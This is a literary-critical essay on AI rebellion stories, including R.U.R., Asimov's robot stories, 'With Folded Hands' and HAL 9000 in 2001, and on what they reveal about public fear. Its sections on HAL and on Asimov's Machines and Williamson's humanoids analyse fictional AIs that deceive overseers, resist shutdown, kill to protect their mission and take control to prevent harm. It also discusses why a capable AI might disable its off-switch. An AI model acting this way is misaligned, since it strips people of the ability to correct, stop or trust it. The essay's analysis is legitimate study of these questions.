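# Stories of AI turning on its makers, and what they show about public fear of AI domination

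## What counts as an AI rebellion story, and what it can show about fear

In an AI rebellion story, an artificial being acts against the people who made it or whom it exists to serve. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and destroy their makers. In later stories, the rebels range from spaceship computers to a start-up's software in HBO's comedy *Silicon Valley*. How well such stories reflect public fear depends on what the machines do and why, and on how each story relates to its audience's beliefs.

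Older tales of artificial beings were mostly hopeful. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, trace the idea back to the *Iliad*, where golden handmaidens help the smith god Hephaestus at his forge, and to Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw boulders at invaders. The handmaidens are ideal servants and Talos is an ideal soldier. Tales became more suspicious in the Middle Ages, when scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to have built a bronze head that could answer any question. Those tales end badly, but the harm is mainly to the head, which is sometimes destroyed by people who mistrust it. *Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological paper on the assumptions behind AI, reduces this whole tradition to two outcomes, in which the artificial being either serves obediently or turns on its creators.

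### What sets a machine against people

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the usual model for the modern rebellion story. A young scientist brings a creature to life and abandons it, and it kills the people he loves. The creature is made of flesh, but *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre, treats the novel as the pattern for later stories about machines.

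Many stories about frightening machines fall outside the definition. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), a young man falls in love with an automaton called Olimpia, then goes mad and kills himself after learning what she is, but Olimpia never turns on anyone. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people depend on a vast system and worship it, and disaster comes when it breaks down. In an apocryphal tale about Descartes, sailors open a chest in which he keeps a clockwork copy of his dead daughter, and when it sits up to greet them, they throw it into the sea.

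The machines in the stories that do fit have different motives. A domination motive is a fictional machine's wish to rule, replace or exterminate humans, as distinct from any other reason it has for harming them. The robot in Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934) has this motive. He takes over the world and is about to remake humanity in the image of the robot when his regime falls, according to an essay from Aberystwyth University. The AI in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) instead schemes its way out of the limits its owners set. When the hero asks whether it is running the world now, it answers, "Things aren't different. Things are things," in a passage that NDTV quotes.

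A goal is misspecified when a system carries it out as worded and produces a result its makers did not want. In one version of the legend of the golem, the clay servant of Jewish folklore, a rabbi's wife tells it to fetch water and it keeps fetching until the house floods. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* describes a larger-scale example from science fiction, in which robots have a "Prime Directive" to keep people safe. They forbid every risky activity and lobotomise anyone who resists, to make them happy. The robots end up in charge because the order, read literally, requires it.

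Many writers on AI risk have in mind something closer to this sort of failure than to conquest. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) contrasts the malevolent machines of popular film with the serious literature, which is mostly concerned with AI that is indifferent to people. Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* quotes Stephen Hawking making a similar point, that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence."

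Self-preservation means acting to stop anyone from switching the machine off or replacing it. A machine may do this for its own sake, as in *Blade Runner* (1982), where artificial workers rebel to extend the four-year lifespan their makers gave them. A machine that does not care about its own existence may still do it, because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off. Notre Dame Magazine says pulling the plug on a very capable AI might fail for this reason, since the system would have grounds to disable the switch. When a machine with a misspecified goal also preserves itself in this second way, the result can look exactly like tyranny to the people it affects.

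The Frankenstein complex is the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's name for people's fear that an artificial creature will turn on its creator. The term implies nothing about what machines want. In Shelley's novel, Frankenstein himself has this fear. He tears up the half-finished mate he had promised his creature because he dreads that the pair would breed a race dangerous to mankind. The SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* dates the phrase to Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" of March 1947. Asimov meant it as a criticism and, according to Aberystwyth University, elsewhere explained it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". But in the line where the phrase first appears, which Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex* reprints, the complex "has a certain justification". The term is more useful without Asimov's criticism, as a label for a fear that may or may not be reasonable.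 According to Robohub, whether people in general have this fear at all is endlessly debated.

Asimov also complained that writers before him had only one robot plot, in which the robot destroys its creator. That plot was common, but the SF Encyclopedia calls his complaint "a trifle disingenuous" because Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (January 1939) and several earlier tales had sympathetic robots.

### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

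In the best-known survey of these stories, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Fear | How the hope leads to the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: loss of one's identity | A person who lets technology extend life far enough may become more machine than human |
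| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: people become redundant | Machines that do all the work leave people without a role |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | Perfect artificial company makes human company seem poor |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | The force that protects a people turns on them |

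*Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Sarah Baker, 2024) draws on a corpus that includes the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that was still in print or had become classic, and non-fiction such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. These are successful works, almost all from the English-speaking West. The corpus therefore gives a good idea of which hopes and fears famous works contain, but not of what share of the public holds any of them.

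In each pair, the hope becomes the fear when people lose control of the machine, even if its abilities stay the same. Cave and Dihal argue that the conditions for fulfilling each hope also make the bad outcome possible. Dihal, summarising a Cambridge lecture, explains that the humanlike qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes would also let it choose not to. For example, a machine needs judgment to run a household, and it could use that judgment to act against the householder. Cave and Dihal's *Nature* essay describes the underlying wish as one for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", and that wish is unstable. Films provide some evidence that control is central to these stories. At a workshop for the Royal Society's report, a researcher presented an analysis of a dataset of over 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring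 motif in films about AI.

Dominance and uprising are the pair closest to the rebellion story. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, describes dominance as protecting the other three hopes: people who live long, work little and have what they want still need to defend that life, and they hope AI will give them better weapons. To be worth having, such a weapon must be stronger than anything an enemy can field, act faster than a human commander could, and choose its own tactics when nobody has time to advise it. Each of these improvements also weakens the owners' position if the weapon ever acts against them, because it could defeat their own army and leave them no time to respond. A bronze giant that can keep every ship away from Crete, for example, could as easily keep every Cretan from leaving. The hope differs from the fear only in that the owners still command the weapon. If they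 lose that command, they face a loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

Control of an AI weapon can fail in several ways, and "uprising" describes some of them only loosely. A rival may seize the weapon. The weapon may carry out a badly worded order, resist shutdown because its task is unfinished, or want to rule. Only in the last case is the AI motivated by domination. The hope of using AI to gain power over others is also one-sided, because that power benefits whoever holds it and threatens everyone else.

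The four pairs classify what people stand to gain or lose, but not the machine's reasons for acting. Cave and Dihal's list of robot rebels places HAL 9000, Skynet and Ava of *Ex Machina* in one lineage, though the three want very different things. Baker applies the scheme to individual films and finds all four fears, including uprising, in *Minority Report* (2002), although no machine revolts in that film and its police rely on human psychics to predict crimes. The uprising category is so broad that it identifies the subjects of these films fairly well but explains little about what drives their plots.

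### How a story may relate to a public fear

A rebellion story that draws a large audience may be expressing a fear that people already have. According to a summary from Aberystwyth University, Asimov thought myths work this way, because people have always feared powerful forces beyond their control, such as storms and floods, and have dramatised those fears in stories. Supporting the same claim about AI requires evidence of the fear from outside the story. The fear should appear before the story does, in letters, newspapers or, for recent decades, surveys, and it should also appear among people who have never encountered the story. Without such evidence, the argument is circular, since the only evidence for the fear is the story it is supposed to explain.

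The story may instead create the fear. Asimov believed that *Frankenstein*, with its stage and film versions, had been enormously influential. *Culture in the Code* makes the broader claim that once one way of imagining AI becomes dominant, the alternatives become unthinkable. Testing these causal claims requires comparing people who encountered the story with similar people who did not, and measuring both groups' beliefs before and after. Ideally, people are assigned to the groups at random. If viewers choose for themselves, a link between watching and worrying proves little, since worried people may seek out such films. The change in belief should also last beyond the day of viewing. Media-effects studies test claims of this kind.

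Or the machine may stand for something else. According to the Aberystwyth essay, Čapek most likely meant that treating people like machines turns them into machines. In *Living machines in our cultural imagination*, Michael Szollosy interprets the demonisation of robots as a two-hundred-year-old fear of the Enlightenment and industrialisation. The Royal Society's report suggests that the dread of rule by a superior intelligence may echo colonial history, in which one group justified its power over another by claiming to be more intelligent. It also offers genetically modified crops as a parallel, since they became a "lightning rod" for worries about globalisation and corporate control.

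Reading a story's machines as a metaphor for factory workers requires two kinds of evidence. The author's stated purpose can show that the metaphor is in the work, as can plot details that make more sense for workers than for machines. Showing that audiences understood the story that way would take viewers' own accounts, or a finding that, for example, people who distrust employers also tend to be uneasy about robots.

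A single story can do all of this at once, for different people. That is one reason to be wary of the rule Baker quotes from Jack Nachbar and Kevin Lause, that a cultural product's popularity is "directly proportional" to how much it reflects its audience's beliefs and values. If the rule held, we could use box-office receipts to measure public fear.

AI rebellion stories are a bad measure of public fear, partly because plots need conflict. The Royal Society's report points out that a story about a perfect world is dull because nothing goes wrong in it. A writer who wants an AI in the plot therefore has a strong reason to make it a problem, whatever the writer or the audience believes. People also enjoy threats they don't believe in. A ghost film can fill cinemas in a country where few adults expect to meet a ghost, and part of the pleasure may be knowing that the danger ends when the film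 does.

The need for conflict does not explain why the machine is so often the enemy. Japanese plots need conflict too, but the Royal Society's 2018 report announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, contrasts the hyper-aggressive machines of Western fiction with those of Japanese fiction, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. The difference might reflect what the two publics believe, but it might equally come from imitation. Lana Wachowski, co-director of *The Matrix*, has complained that studios approve films based on past films. Under that system, one hit like *The Terminator* in 1984 can lead to decades of similar films without the public becoming more afraid.

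Knowing about an idea, worrying about it and expecting it to happen are separate things, and ticket sales don't measure any of them. When Cave and colleagues surveyed the British public, 44% of respondents had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, 45% were concerned by the idea and 30% thought it likely.

### Four questions to ask of each story

What a story might reveal about fear depends on its details. Four questions help identify the details that matter, and they can be applied to *Frankenstein* as an example.

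Whether a rebellion story can show fear of domination depends on what the machine wants. The creature in Shelley's *Frankenstein* wants company, and later revenge. He has no plan to rule anyone, so readers' fear of him isn't evidence that they fear domination.

Rebellion stories differ in what makes the creation turn on its maker. The SF Encyclopedia points out that Frankenstein's creature starts out gentle and becomes monstrous because his maker and everyone else reject him in horror. A machine that turns because people mistreat it raises a different worry from one that turns as soon as it is clever enough, since people could have prevented the first kind of rebellion by behaving better.

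In common usage, a Frankenstein monster is one that destroys its "irresponsible creator", a phrase that places much of the blame on the human. When a company, an army or a reckless inventor is at fault in a story, the story may play on fear of them.

The ending of *Frankenstein* leaves unclear whether people regain control, because the danger seems to be over but no human ended it. Victor Frankenstein dies pursuing his creature, who then promises to kill himself and goes off across the ice.

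## R.U.R. (1920): artificial workers who revolt

Unlike Frankenstein's creature, the robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* plan to rule others, and their leader admits it. The play appeared in print in 1920 and on stage in 1921, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You're Not a Robot*. It is lighter than its reputation suggests. The novelist Ken MacLeod (2011) did not know it was funny until he read it, and Čapek's Czech text is subtitled a "collective drama" with an introductory comedy. Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), in the English stage version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, opens in the head office of an island factory, where the general manager, Harry Domin, is dictating letters about orders for thousands of robots at a time.

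### Workers built without wants

The robots in the play are alive. A physiologist known as old Rossum discovered a substance that behaves like living matter and tried to make a man from it to prove that God was no longer necessary. The attempt took ten years, and the result lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, saw a business in it. He left out the parts of human anatomy that a worker doesn't need, such as those for playing the piano or feeling happy, and made a simpler creature that only works. The factory mixes the ingredients for a thousand robots at a time in kneading troughs and spins nerves and veins by the mile. Such beings are now called androids, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Robots*.

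Customers buy the robots because they are cheap. A robot costs $150 with its clothes and three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food, and it replaces two and a half workmen. Busman, the commercial manager, expects any factory that does not buy robots to go out of business. Domin's larger aim is a world where goods cost almost nothing, poverty has ended and nobody has to serve anyone else, and he says it will arrive within ten years.

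These early robots seem to have no ambition. When a visitor, Helena Glory, doubts that Domin's typist Sulla is a robot, Domin orders another robot, Marius, to have Sulla cut open as proof, and Sulla does not object. Helena represents a Humanity League that wants to free the robots and pay them wages. The managers find this very funny, because there is nothing a robot would want to buy. Now and then, however, a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The company calls this "Robot's Cramp" and sends the robot to the stamping mill to be destroyed. The managers think the cause is a mechanical fault, but Helena thinks it may be a sort of revolt.

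### From obedience to extermination

Ten years later Helena is Domin's wife, and his plans have gone wrong. Workers in America rose against the robots and smashed them, and other people armed the robots against the workers. Governments then turned robots into soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory, and Helena assumes that their commander ordered it. Another item reports a week with no human births. Dr Gall, who runs the company's experimental department, connects this with the robots, whose numbers are making people superfluous.

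Over the past three years, Gall has also secretly altered a few hundred robots, chiefly in their "irritability", because Helena asked him to give them souls. She hoped that robots who were more like people would not hate them. One of the altered robots, Radius, has a better brain than any human, and Helena put him in the library so that he could read everything. One morning he smashes the statues in the drawing room and refuses to work. "I don't want a master," he tells her. "I want to be master over others." When she suggests that the company might put him in charge of many robots, he says he wants to be master over people.

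The robot Radius plainly wants to dominate humans. He does not ask for wages, rest or a home of his own, and he would rather go to the stamping mill than keep working for humans. He says people are weaker and less skilful than robots and only give orders. Helena saves him from the mill.

Robots in Havre then issue a manifesto to all the world's robots. In it they call man a parasite and an outlaw, order the killing of every human being and tell the robots to spare factories, railways and mines so that they can return to work afterwards. The rebels seize the weapons, the ships and the telegraphs, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. When they surround the managers' house, the managers decide to offer old Rossum's manuscript, without which nobody can make a robot, in exchange for their lives. Helena then confesses that she burned it that morning, hoping to shut down the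 factory. The robots storm the house and kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands.

A year later Alquist is the last human on earth. The robots have dug a billion tons of coal and made more goods than they have room for, with no one to use them. They are also wearing out and cannot make new robots. In a single visit, Radius begs Alquist for the formula, calls him "Master" and threatens to kill him. People never regain control, but the robots' rule can last only about twenty more years.

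In Selver and Playfair's English version, when Alquist asks why the robots destroyed mankind, Radius replies, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." Another robot may say the line in Čapek's original, because the cast list of another English version includes a robot called Damon who does not appear in Selver and Playfair's. In either case, the line shows that the robots' wish to rule does not come from superior intelligence alone. They believe they learned it from people, and Radius had a whole library in which to find examples.

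The last scene offers another way of becoming human. Two of the humanised robots, Primus and a robot also named Helena, each volunteer to go to the dissecting room in the other's place, and Alquist sends them away as a new Adam and Eve. Endersby's (2022) Gresham College lecture, *Robots in Science Fiction*, examines the idea that emotion, more than reason, defines human beings in robot stories from *R.U.R.* to *Ex Machina*. This idea suits the ending well but is a weaker fit for Radius, whose strong emotions are fear, pride and hatred.

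### Whose fault it is

Čapek has his characters argue about blame while the robots mass outside. Hallemeier, who runs the robots' training, blames only the robots. Gall blames himself for altering them, and Helena insists that he did it for her sake. Busman calculates that Gall altered only about one robot in a million, so he thinks the alteration hardly matters and that the sheer number of robots doomed them. Domin takes this as an accusation, and Busman answers that the managers never decided the number: "It's the demand that controls the output." Alquist accuses everyone in the room, himself included, of having destroyed mankind "for our own selfish ends, for profit, for progress."

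Gall and Busman can both be right. According to the synopsis in the 1923 edition, Gall's few hundred robots were enough to supply ringleaders, and the millions of ordinary robots, many already trained as soldiers, made up the army. Gall's alteration would then explain why a revolt began, and the trade in cheap labour and troops would explain why nobody could stop it.

Almost everyone had a part in that trade. Gall says universities petitioned for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refused to listen, governments wanted bigger armies and manufacturers kept ordering robots. Nobody dared to demand a complete stop, he says, because people found it convenient to have robots do their work and would have stoned anyone who tried to end it. Alquist thinks giving up work was itself a mistake. He sees virtue in toil and prays for mankind to "return to their labors".

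In the play, humans have stopped having children. If this continued, they would die out even with perfectly obedient robots, so the revolt led by the robot Radius only hastens their extinction. A spectator could leave the theatre afraid of employers, arms buyers or a life of idleness without believing that any machine would ever want power.

Čapek replied to a London debate about the play in the *Saturday Review* in 1923. He wrote that he had been more interested in the people than in the robots, and that his subject was a conflict in which every side is right. He thought Domin was right that machines free people from drudgery, and Alquist was right that this freedom demoralises them. He also thought Busman, Helena and even the rebelling robots were right. This fits the text fairly closely, since the catastrophe depends on both Domin, who wants to end poverty, and Helena, who wants to end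 cruelty.

### The slavery and class reading

Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds*, in the collection *AI Narratives* (2020), compares *R.U.R.* and two later works with the long history of slave revolts. She argues that people who achieved a life of ease in the past did so by passing their labour to an exploited underclass. Passing it to a machine raises a comparable ethical problem if the machine has a mind, but not if it only supplies muscle power. If human slaves rebelled justly, intelligent machines might also have a right to rebel. Henrickson (2020), reviewing the collection, quotes Dihal's conclusion that uprising stories reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools" and are not about the technology itself.

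The word "robot" supports her view. It comes from the Czech *robota*, the compulsory work that serfs owed to a lord. According to the SF Encyclopedia, this makes it clear that Čapek meant to comment on slavery, class, race and social revolution. But the same entry credits his brother Josef with proposing the word, which makes it weaker evidence of Čapek's intentions. Čapek published the play in Prague three years after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, and MacLeod thinks the robots' manifesto strongly echoes that revolution. Other parts of the rebellion remind him of a slave or colonial uprising.

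McCormick's thesis *Now There's No Difference* interprets the rebellion through the German philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master comes to depend on the slave's work, while the slave gains skill and self-awareness by working. Radius makes roughly this complaint when he tells Helena that robots can do everything and people do nothing but talk. After the robots win, the dependence is reversed. They wanted no master, but they find that they cannot continue without one man's help.

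Many details of the plot make more sense for workers than for machines:

- Domin corrects Helena when she speaks of a town council "engaging" robots, because robots are "bought and sold".
- He describes his dream as an aristocracy living off "millions of mechanical slaves".
- A robot that refuses to work goes to its death.
- After the first news of the revolt, Domin plans to build "National Robots" in different colours and with different languages, and to stir up hatred between them so that they never unite. Empires have used that policy on people, and it would be an odd precaution against faulty equipment.
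- Radius kills managers and spares the one man who does manual labour.

Other details don't fit a reading of the robots as oppressed workers. Until Gall intervenes, the robots want nothing and feel almost no pain, unlike slaves, who have wants before anyone enslaves them, so it is hard to say whom the company is wronging. The robots' manifesto never mentions freedom or rest, and it requires them to return to work as soon as the killing is over. They also exterminate the human poor along with the rich.

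The biggest difficulty with reading the robots as the working class is that the play already has human workers, and the robots are their enemy. The robots take their jobs, and when American workers revolt, they face armed robots. A spectator in 1921 who feared revolution could see the robots as a mob, while one who feared unemployment could see them as machines replacing workers. The script supports both readings, but it cannot show which was more typical of audiences.

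Another reading, closer to the play's comedy, is that people become like machines. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes the anxiety behind the robot as a fear that humanlike machines will turn into "machinelike humans". Čapek jokes about this in the first act, when Helena refuses to believe that Sulla is a robot, then mistakes the human managers for robots, calls them brothers and offers to liberate them. The two readings support each other, because treating a worker as a device is a way of enslaving him. The revolt is not a forecast about technology in either reading.

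### Asimov's robots, which cannot revolt

Isaac Asimov, who named the Frankenstein complex, thought engineers would build safeguards into robots as they do into other dangerous tools. His story "Runaround" (1942) sets these out as the Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

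Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would have prevented Radius from leading the revolt. The First Law forbids robots to harm humans, and the Second requires them to obey orders, so he could not have killed anyone or refused to work. The Third lets a robot protect itself, but not by harming a human or disobeying an order.

Asimov got his plots from the laws' side effects. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. They give the order casually, so it carries little weight, and Speedy is an expensive model with a stronger than usual instinct to protect itself. Speedy retreats when it gets close to a danger near the selenium pool, then turns back to obey the order, and ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two impulses balance. One engineer breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly heat, where the First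 Law compels Speedy to rescue him. Speedy never means any harm, but it nearly kills both men by following its rules.

The Three Laws address the owners' fear better than the robots' grievance. The Second Law requires a robot to obey people even when their orders are unfair to it, which comes close to defining a slave who cannot rebel. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* makes a similar point about Asimov's "Robbie" (1940), comparing its robot nursemaid to the loyal "Mammy" stereotype of the same period. If Dihal is right that an intelligent machine could rebel justly, Asimov's laws protect the people who benefit from the injustice without ending it.

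### Protective machines that take charge

The Three Laws also have a gap unrelated to slavery. The First Law forbids robots to let humans come to harm through inaction, and much of the harm in *R.U.R.* occurs while the robots are obeying orders. Robots bound by this law would have to intervene when people lost their livelihoods and stopped having children. They would have to interfere with their orders and then with the people giving them, and would soon be governing humans.

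Asimov followed this line of thought himself in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four great computers, called the Machines, plan the world's economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small errors appear, such as a canal behind schedule and a factory that has to lay off workers. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the computers' instructions to discredit them. He consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, who concludes that the Machines expected the disobedience and allowed for it. The errors are deliberate and do just enough damage to ease the Machines' opponents out of positions of influence.

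Calvin's explanation starts from the First Law. Because the Machines serve so many people, the law has come to mean, for them, that they may not let humanity come to harm. Humanity now depends on their planning, so they must protect themselves for its sake. They must do this gently, since even their opponents are human, and secretly, because people would suffer from knowing. Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, since it was always at the mercy of economic forces and wars, and she thinks the change may be wonderful.

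Jack Williamson had written a much darker version three years earlier, in "With Folded Hands" (1947). Its robots are sleek black humanoids whose Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". These duties conflict because people often order things that might hurt them, and the humanoids always choose guarding over obeying. They arrive in a small town offering free service, and householders sign over their property in return. Soon nobody may drive, cook or open a door unaided. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after a war fought with weapons based on his own discoveries, to prevent another.

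In both stories the machines take power without a revolt because their instruction requires them to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it, ranks protection above obedience, and sets no limit on how much protection is enough. Almost any free choice carries some risk, so a machine that can remove the choice has a reason to do so. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, since that would leave people unprotected. Such a machine does not need a desire to dominate, and making it more obedient to its basic rule only increases its control over people. The defence computer in *Colossus* later claims power on similar grounds.

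Almost anyone would say that Williamson's humanoids have a misspecified goal, and even their inventor wants to destroy them. Asimov's Machines are a harder case, because they deliver the peace and plenty that people built them for. Someone who cares only about welfare may see nothing wrong with their rule, while someone who values self-government will side with Byerley. The fear in these two stories differs from the fear of Radius, because the machines don't hate people or issue a manifesto against them.

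Sledge tries to resist by aiming a weapon at the distant planet from which a central machine directs the humanoids, but the attack fails. The humanoids bear him no grudge. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them. After seeing this, the main character, Underhill, who sells robots, quickly assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy so that they won't operate on him too.

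## 2001: A Space Odyssey (1968): a computer with conflicting orders

HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, may do harm because it has two orders that it cannot obey together, whereas Williamson's humanoids do harm by following one order without limit. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick and a novel alongside it, gave this explanation for HAL's behavior, but nothing in the finished film confirms it.

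### What HAL does in the film

The computer HAL 9000 controls every system on a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL chats with the crew and beats Poole at chess. In a television interview, it claims that no 9000 computer "has ever made a mistake or distorted information".

Later HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission, and mentions rumours of something dug up on the moon. *Impossible Spectacle of 2001* (Asimov's Science Fiction, 2025) quotes HAL as saying it has never shaken off the suspicion that there are "some extremely odd things about this mission". Bowman guesses that HAL is testing him for a psychology report. Moments later HAL announces that a part in the ship's antenna, its link with Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

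Bowman fetches the part and finds nothing wrong with it. Mission Control's own 9000 computer contradicts HAL's diagnosis. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error and suggests reinstalling the part to see whether it fails. The two astronauts shut themselves in a pod, a small craft for work outside the ship, where they think HAL cannot hear them. They agree that they will have to disconnect HAL if the part keeps working, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

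When Poole goes out to reinstall the part, HAL uses Poole's pod to kill him. Bowman leaves in a second pod to recover him and forgets his helmet. While he is away, HAL cuts off life support to the three sleeping men, and a screen displays "Life Functions Terminated". *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017), a study based on Kubrick's archive, compares the phrase to the bureaucratic euphemisms of the Holocaust.

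Bowman returns and orders HAL to open the doors. HAL refuses. In the dialogue that the University of Illinois reprints, it says that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it", and that it knows the astronauts were planning to disconnect it, which it also can't allow. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory modules one at a time. HAL admits to some poor decisions, tells him it is afraid, and sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly until it stops. A recorded briefing then plays, and Bowman learns that the voyage's purpose is connected with an alien object found on the moon, and that HAL was the only one on board who knew.

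### Clarke's explanation and Kubrick's

The briefing shows that HAL was keeping a secret, but nobody in the film connects the secret with the killings. Audiences in April 1968 could decide whether HAL was faulty, proud, frightened or devoted to the mission. Clarke's novel came out that July, though according to the SF Encyclopedia he had finished it two years before the film's release and Kubrick had held it back.

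*Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) quotes the passages in which Clarke describes HAL's mind. HAL is aware only of a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth". It has begun to make mistakes but would have denied this, "like a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms". Then it faces disconnection, which it sees as an unthinkable loss of consciousness. It decides to defend itself, remove the source of its frustrations and continue the mission alone, as its orders for an extreme emergency require.

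In Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), which became a film in 1984, HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, gives a fuller diagnosis. He built HAL for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment". Officials then ordered it to hide the discovery on the moon from Bowman and Poole, so HAL could not discuss the mission with them without either breaking the secrecy order or going against its design. It could hardly ask the astronauts for help, because explaining the problem would give away the secret. Killing them would satisfy both requirements, since HAL would have nobody on board to deceive and could still report everything truthfully to Earth.

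HAL can choose that solution only if its instructions don't rank the crew's lives above both orders. Asimov's First Law would have ruled it out. In the earliest draft of *2001*, the computer was a robot called Socrates, and when its designer asked it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men, it refused, citing the First Law.

Kubrick, interviewed by Gelmis for *The Film Director as Superstar*, instead described HAL as having an emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". He thought any computer that was cleverer than people and could learn from experience would develop emotions, and could have a nervous breakdown. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* presents this as a rival to the conflicting-orders theory. Both could be true, since keeping the secret might have caused HAL's first mistake and pride might have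 made that mistake unbearable. Clarke's comparison with a neurotic in denial comes close to this combined explanation. But the two theories imply different remedies, because telling the astronauts the truth would probably have prevented the disaster if Clarke is right, while on Kubrick's account any error might have set it off.

The conflict was in the script before Kubrick took it out. In a draft from late 1965, reproduced on the website Daily Script, Poole asks HAL whether the mission has any purpose beyond continuing the space programme and learning about the planets. HAL assures him that it has none. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) quotes an early screenplay in which Mission Control blames an "incompatible conflict" between HAL's truth programming and its instructions to lie. Abrams dates the decisive changes to the months after November 1967, when Kubrick dropped the narration and drastically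 reduced the explanatory scenes. Clarke's explanation is therefore older than the finished film. Kubrick still chose to release the film without it, leaving HAL's motive open. He told Gelmis that some ambiguity was valuable because it let audiences "fill in" the experience themselves.

### What HAL wants

On any of these accounts, HAL doesn't want to dominate people. In the television interview, it says it is putting itself to "the fullest possible use", which it thinks is all a conscious entity can hope for, according to Shmoop's study guide *HAL (Douglas Rain)*. Asked whether depending on people frustrates it, HAL replies that it enjoys working with them. It controls the whole ship but never uses that control to demand anything from Earth. If it had killed Bowman as well, it would have flown on to Jupiter to finish a job that humans had given it. It would have had no people aboard to command,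 whereas the robot Radius in *R.U.R.* wanted to be master over people.

HAL comes closest to taking command in the 1965 draft. After Poole's death, Bowman wants to wake the other astronauts, but HAL objects. It cites a subroutine under which the computer must take control when the crew are "dead or incapacitated", and says Bowman is too upset to judge. Even here, HAL relies on a rule that people wrote. It gives way when Bowman threatens to disconnect it, then opens the ship's doors to space and kills the sleeping astronauts.

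The other machines don't side with HAL either. The computer at Mission Control contradicts it. In another abandoned draft, part of which appears in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a second HAL encourages Bowman as he disconnects the first, which it calls "dangerously unreliable".

Self-preservation becomes a motive only when the astronauts discuss shutting HAL down. HAL makes the false fault report earlier, before anyone has threatened it. The supposedly faulty part is in the ship's link with Earth, so a viewer may suspect that HAL planned to cut the ship off, but the film doesn't confirm this or rule it out. All four deaths come after HAL reads the astronauts' lips.

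It is harder to tell whether HAL wants to survive for its own sake. At the pod bay doors it mentions both the mission and the plan to disconnect it, and Clarke's novel also gives it both motives. *2010* separates them. Chandra restarts HAL and later explains that the human crew can escape only by leaving it behind to be destroyed, and HAL agrees to help them. A machine that valued its own existence above everything else would have refused. But Clarke wrote that scene fourteen years after the first film, so it doesn't establish what Kubrick's HAL felt.

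### Whom the story blames

In Clarke's version, most of the blame falls on the officials who demanded secrecy. In the film of *2010*, Chandra says that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie". The order comes from Heywood Floyd, a senior space official, in the novel of *2010*, but in the film he is cleared and the White House is to blame.

There is no such accusation in the 1968 film, and HAL looks much guiltier. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote the main essay in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, does not excuse HAL simply for being a machine. HAL can have beliefs about its own beliefs, which Dennett considers necessary for moral responsibility. He then considers excuses a human defendant might offer, such as insanity, brainwashing and duress. As HAL's lawyer, he would argue that Bowman's decision to disconnect HAL was an assault and that HAL acted in self-defence. Bowman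 removes the memory modules without smashing them, so the disconnection could be reversed, but HAL may not know this. If it doesn't, Dennett would put some of the blame on its trainers for never explaining it.

Self-defence is a much better excuse for HAL's attacks on Poole and Bowman than for the killing of the three sleeping crewmen. The sleeping men had threatened nobody, though HAL might have feared what they would do when they woke. Secrecy does not clearly explain their deaths either. In the 1965 draft, Poole has heard a rumour that they already know the mission's real purpose. If they do, HAL had no need to lie to them.

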